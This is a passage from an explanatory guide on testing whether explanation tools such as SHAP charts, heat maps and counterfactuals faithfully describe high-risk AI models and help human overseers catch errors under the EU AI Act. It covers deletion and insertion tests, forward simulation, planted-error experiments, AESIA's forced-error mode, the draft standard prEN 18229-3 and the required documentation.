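| Tool | Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | The points divide up the difference between A's score and that of an applicant with no problems. | The points don't add up to the difference. |
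| Counterfactual | Without the missed payment, the model would have given A 19%. | The model gives the altered file another score. |
| Heat map | The marked areas raised the pneumonia score. | The score doesn't fall when the tester covers them. |
| Written reason | The line about her team raised candidate B's score. | B's score is the same without the line. |

SHAP's values for A pass the test in the table. They would fail if the software company told officers that the chart shows how far the score would drop without each problem, because the score drops by 35 points without the missed payment and the chart shows 25.

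The provider should also decide before testing which result it will accept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that people can justify any oversight design in hindsight as the best possible one. For example, a provider that finds officers catch 55% of errors can easily persuade itself that its target had been 50%.

### Deletion and insertion tests

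Many explanations rank inputs by importance. A *deletion test* removes the inputs one at a time, most important first, and records the model's score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score should change quickly. An *insertion test* starts from a neutral case and adds the applicant's real values in the same order.

In the credit example, removing an input can mean setting it to "no problem". SHAP ranks A's missed payment first, high debt second and short employment last. The table compares this order with its reverse, which an officer might believe after hearing that A "has not been in the job long enough":

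| Order | Scores after each deletion | Average | Scores after each insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, debt, employment | 19%, 9%, 5% | 11% | 20%, 50%, 54% | 41.3% |
| Employment, debt, missed payment | 50%, 20%, 5% | 25% | 9%, 19%, 54% | 27.3% |
| Mean of all six possible orders | 31%, 14.7%, 5% | 16.9% | 14.7%, 31%, 54% | 33.2% |

For a refused applicant, a faithful ranking has a low deletion average and a high insertion average. SHAP's order does better than the mean of all orders on both, and the reversed order does worse on both. The last row gives a baseline, since an average of 11% is hard to interpret alone. With hundreds of inputs, the company can't try every order, but it can compare the explanation with a few hundred random orders.

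The two tests can also give different results for an incomplete explanation. If the screen named only the missed payment, deleting it would lower A's score to 19% and reverse the refusal, so the explanation would look complete. But inserting the missed payment into a file without problems gives a score of only 20%, too low for a refusal. The refusal therefore also depended on something else, the debt.

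Neither test checks the size of the numbers. LIME's 30, 25 and 4 points for A get the same result as SHAP's 25, 20 and 4 because the order is the same. A provider that makes claims about the number of points has to check those numbers as well.

### Unrealistic inputs

The main objection to these tests is that deleting inputs can create cases that can't occur. In the credit example every combination is possible, but suppose a real file contains a total debt of €40,000 and monthly repayments of €600. If the tester sets the debt to zero and leaves the repayments, the model scores someone who repays €600 a month on no debt. The training data contained no such person. If the score then falls from 54% to 8%, the tester can't tell whether the debt was important or the model behaves oddly with an impossible file.

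Images have the same problem. To delete part of an X-ray, software may paint that part black, blur it or fill it with the average brightness. A black square has sharp edges that lungs don't have, and it may raise the model's score for a pneumothorax because trapped air also looks dark.

Testers can instead replace the deleted value with a realistic one. But people who repay €600 a month typically owe something like €40,000, so the software would put nearly the same debt back, and the score would barely move even if the model relied heavily on the debt. Testers can also retrain the model without that input. But the new model could learn to predict just as well from the repayments, so testers would learn about the new model and little about the one the bank uses.

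For tables, the easiest remedy is to delete related inputs together, here both debt entries, and report one result for "debt". For images, the provider can repeat the test with two or three kinds of replacement and rely only on conclusions that hold for all of them. If Grad-CAM does better than integrated gradients with blurring but worse with black squares, the provider hasn't established which is more faithful.

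The objection is weaker when the overseer asks about a changed file. An officer who corrects a wrong entry wants to know what the model does with the corrected file, however unusual it is, and can find out exactly by running the model on it.

### Checks with a known answer

A provider can also test its tool on a model with a known dependency. The software company could train a copy of its model to add 20 points for applicants from one postcode, then check whether the chart puts the postcode near the top for those applicants. If the tool misses this deliberate dependency, it will probably miss accidental ones too. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the real model may depend on its inputs in less obvious ways.

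The weight-randomisation test is a useful minimum check for heat maps. The hint test shows whether the reasons a language model writes leave out an influence that the tester planted.

All these tests need to include files on which the system was wrong, since an overseer most needs the tool for those. The provider should also report results by group. An attribution method could be reliable for employees but poor for the self-employed, whose income varies more, and an overall average would hide the difference.

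A provider can make explanations look better than the model is, so testers need access to the model itself.

### Forward simulation

Even a faithful explanation fails if officers misread it. In *forward simulation*, people see a case with its explanation and predict the model's output. A second group makes the same predictions without the explanation, and the difference in accuracy between the groups measures how much the explanation helped.

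The explanation can give the answer away, though. If a chart for A shows three long bars pointing towards "refusal", an officer can predict the refusal without understanding the bars. The company learns more by showing the officer A's score and chart, then asking what the model would do with a different file. For example, would the bank lend to A without the high debt? An officer who treats the chart's points as a forecast will wrongly answer no. If several officers make this mistake, the company knows that its chart encourages it and can show the itemised sum instead.

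The credit model allows eight kinds of file, each with three entries that could change, which makes 24 possible questions. The bank's decision changes in only eight of them, so an officer who always answers "no change" would be right 67% of the time. The test should contain equal numbers of both kinds of question, so that this strategy is right only half the time.

Forward simulation mainly tests understanding of the reasons for an output. The provider also needs simple questions about what the output means, such as "Of 100 applicants with this score, how many fail to repay?" For a conformal set that contains only "repay", the provider could ask officers whether the bank will grant the loan. Officers who say yes have confused the set with the bank's policy.

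The participants should be similar to the intended overseers and have the training that the instructions recommend. The company's own developers know too much about the model to represent a loan officer. A small group is enough to find a common misreading. If a third of officers make a certain mistake, a group of ten has a 98% chance of including at least one who does. Ten people aren't enough to estimate how common the mistake is, but the company can already change the screen to prevent it.

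### Planted errors

An officer who can predict the model's outputs perfectly may still follow them when they are wrong. To measure this, the provider mixes wrong outputs into a set of ordinary cases, randomly assigns overseers to work with or without the tool, and compares how many wrong outputs each group accepts. The set should also include correct outputs, because otherwise an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The provider can then calculate over-reliance and under-reliance as in the experiments on explanations.

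The errors have to look like those that occur in real use. Suppose an applicant's only problem is high debt, and a tester changes the displayed score from 15% to 50% without changing the chart. The chart's points no longer match the score, and officers may notice a contradiction that the real system would never produce. A better test is to enter a missed payment that the applicant's bank statements don't show. The model then calculates 50%, the chart lists the missed payment, and an officer can catch the error by comparing the chart with the statements.

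Errors in the model's judgement are harder to plant than clerical errors. A later biopsy can show which scan outputs were wrong, but one applicant who repaid a loan after being given a 50% risk of default doesn't prove that the estimate was too high. The company can use applicants from a group for which it has measured an error, such as people whose scores overstate their risk by 19 points, and see whether officers treat those scores with more caution. It should report these results separately, because a tool that helps officers find clerical errors may not help them spot faulty estimates.

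The other difficulty is sample size. Suppose officers catch 50% of planted errors without the chart, and the company hopes for 65% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 170 judgements of wrong outputs in each group. If every officer judged ten wrong outputs and all the judgements were independent, this would take 17 officers per group. But judgements by the same officer tend to be similar, because some officers are more careful than others. A correlation of only 0.1 between an officer's judgements raises the required number by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to 323 judgements, or 33 officers, per group.

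The result will probably also make the tool look more effective than it is in daily use. People who know they are being tested pay more attention, and a test in which a third of the outputs are wrong keeps them more alert than a year of mostly correct scores does. The provider can lower the share of errors to a realistic level, but each officer then has to review many more cases.

### The forced-error mode

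AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, suggests a *forced-error mode*, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the organisation can see how its staff respond. The provider builds this mode and restricts it to test environments, since a deliberate error in live use could cause real harm. The test environment should have the same kind of data and cases as live operation. The deployer uses the mode before putting the system into service, and again for training.

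AESIA's examples are an insulin pump and a system that grants aid to families. The pump's software proposes an unsuitable dose for a patient with abnormal blood values, and the doctor must notice this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. With the aid system, an official must spot an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs. Anyone who compares the output with the file can see both errors, so the exercise tests whether people check, but a system's real mistakes may be much less obvious.

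AESIA links the mode to automation bias under Article 14(4)(b), not to the interpretation of outputs under point (c). The provider can make it serve both purposes by letting the deployer switch the interpretation tool on and off during the exercise. If a hospital's doctors catch six of ten wrong doses with the explanation and six of ten without it, the hospital has measured their vigilance and found no clear sign that the explanation helps. Ten cases are far too few to be conclusive, but if many deployers run the exercise and agree to share their results, the provider can collect data that it would struggle to gather alone.

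### Checklists or experiments

Experiments with dozens of professionals are expensive, so auditors may prefer checklists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares the two approaches for Article 14 as a whole. Typical checklist items would be that the overseer is adequately trained or that the system has a stop button. Checklists are quick to use and fit the way auditors already work, but an organisation can tick every item while its overseers miss most errors. There is also no natural limit to how detailed a checklist should be.

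Experiments measure what overseers do, but they require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one setting may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. The paper suggests combining the methods and running an experiment when the checklist does not give a clear enough result.

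That sequence suits a stop button better than an interpretation tool. With an interpretation tool, a clear but misleading result is more dangerous than an unclear one. The untested heat map in the hospital example would satisfy an item such as "the system highlights the regions relevant to its output", because it colours the areas where a radiologist would look.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete activities and divides these into controls, which examine processes and documents, and tests, which examine how the system behaves. All seven activities for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that a person can take over at any time, and none concerns the interpretation of outputs.

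Buscemi and colleagues list tests for explanations under transparency. One verifies that the system offers explanations people can understand and that it uses a recognised technique, such as feature attribution. Another checks whether visualisation tools highlight relevant regions. A provider could pass both with an explanation that misdescribes the model. Buscemi and colleagues don't claim that the list is exhaustive, so a provider can add a deletion test and a forward simulation.

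A broader reason not to stop at a checklist is that many common assumptions about how people monitor decision-making systems are too optimistic, according to the EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor. It warns that accepting them uncritically can lead to flawed oversight and harm. Checklists still help organise the work, and the EDPS has since published its own, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

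A provider can sensibly use a checklist for anything a person can verify by looking at the product, such as whether the chart names its reference applicant or the manual defines "default". Checking faithfulness requires tests on the model, which take little work once the provider has automated them. Finding misreadings requires a small study with the intended overseers. A large experiment with planted errors is proportionate when the provider claims that its tool helps people catch errors, or when a missed error could seriously harm someone. A provider that makes no such claim for a tool showing a simple itemised sum has a good case for omitting the experiment.

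### The draft standard on human oversight

A harmonised standard could settle some of these choices. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, the third part of a series on trustworthy AI. Older references may be out of date. In December 2025, AESIA's guide still listed a single draft, prEN 18229-1, covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Part 1 now covers only logging, and Part 2 covers transparency.

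The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, is public. Three of its clauses matter most for interpretation tools:

| Clause | Subject, according to its title | Starts on page |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5.2 | Testing for automation bias | 21 |
| 5.6.1 | Help for overseers in interpreting outputs | 21 |
| 5.6.2 | Material for training overseers | 22 |

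The draft's titles use "designated persons", apparently to mean overseers. The titles suggest that a provider will have to support the interpretation of outputs, supply training material and test in some way for over-reliance. Only clause 5.5.2 has "testing" in its title. Clause 5.6.1 may contain a test of whether people read outputs correctly, but its title doesn't indicate one, and no title mentions whether explanations are faithful.

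Clause 5.5.2 shares page 21 with the clause on awareness of automation bias and the start of clause 5.6.1, so it can be only a few paragraphs long. That leaves little room for a full test procedure with sample sizes and pass marks. By comparison, the rules for remote biometric identification run from page 24 to page 26. The standard is meant for all sectors, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for comments on the draft. A general text is unlikely to specify how many errors a radiologist or a loan officer should catch, so providers will probably have to justify their own targets.

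The full draft isn't freely published, but DIN sells it from €105.20, and BSI's page offered a link to read and comment on it. The German enquiry ran until 7 October 2026. The edition on sale is still the enquiry draft, which the drafting committee may change in response to comments.

The final text may arrive late for providers. The draft of Part 1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. The draft of Part 3 followed about two months later, so at the same pace it would be published around August 2027, about four months before the high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III systems. The standard will create a presumption of compliance only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal, as it did in October 2026 for the standard on quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma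 armonizada* (2026).

On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Part 2 may matter as well, because the transparency duties in Article 13 include providing information on explaining outputs. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article by a German technical association, treats explainability as supporting transparency and defines it as the level of understanding of how a system reached a result. A provider that buys only Part 3 could therefore miss requirements for its explanation tool. Part 2 was still a draft in early November 2026.

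Until the standards are final, a provider can use the contents list to organise its evidence. A test of over-reliance, a description of its interpretation tools and training material for overseers would give it some evidence for each of the three clauses.

### Instructions for use and technical documentation

Deployers and their overseers read the instructions for use, so these need to explain what the tool shows and when not to trust it. Authorities and the independent bodies that certify some systems read the technical documentation, which needs enough detail for them to check the provider's conclusions. Annex IV to the Act requires that documentation to include an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the documentation may be the only evidence an authority sees that the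 provider met point (c).

For the SHAP chart in the credit example, the two documents could divide the material like this:

| Subject | Instructions for use | Technical documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the points mean, the reference applicant and the model version | Why the company chose this method and reference |
| Faithfulness | A warning not to subtract points to predict a new score | Test files, replacement values, comparison with random orders, results by group |
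| Reading | Common misreadings and the training that prevents them | Participants, questions and all answers |
| Catching errors | Share of wrong scores that officers accepted with and without the chart, for each kind of error | Full results, including those of versions that failed |

The instructions should state results in a form a bank can use. For example, "In our test, officers with the chart found most of the wrong entries, but they caught no more of the overestimated risks than officers without it" shows a loan officer where to be careful, while "The explanations achieved an insertion score of 41.3%" is useless to them. AESIA also expects the provider's manuals to describe the forced-error function so that the deployer can run its own test.

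Small companies may submit the technical documentation in a simplified form, but a short report can still include failures. If the company tried two charts and officers misread one, recording this helps an authority understand the choice and helps the company avoid reintroducing the misread chart later.

The company should record the model version and date with every result, because updates can invalidate it. After retraining, the company can rerun the deletion and insertion tests overnight. It needs a new study with participants only if the screen, the meaning of the score or the intended overseers have changed, or if the explanations look noticeably different. For example, if a bank gives the tool to call-centre staff instead of trained loan officers, the earlier study no longer covers the people using it.

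After the sale, the bank can use its records to check whether the test results hold in practice. The system can store each score with its explanation and the officer's decision. If officers overruled 8% of refusals in the first month and 0.5% a year later, the model may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking. The bank could run the forced-error mode again to help find out which.

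If officers accept more wrong scores with the chart than without it, the company should redesign the chart and test it again, or remove it and give officers the itemised sum. A warning about over-reliance in the manual is not enough, because the chart causing the problem would still be on the screen.
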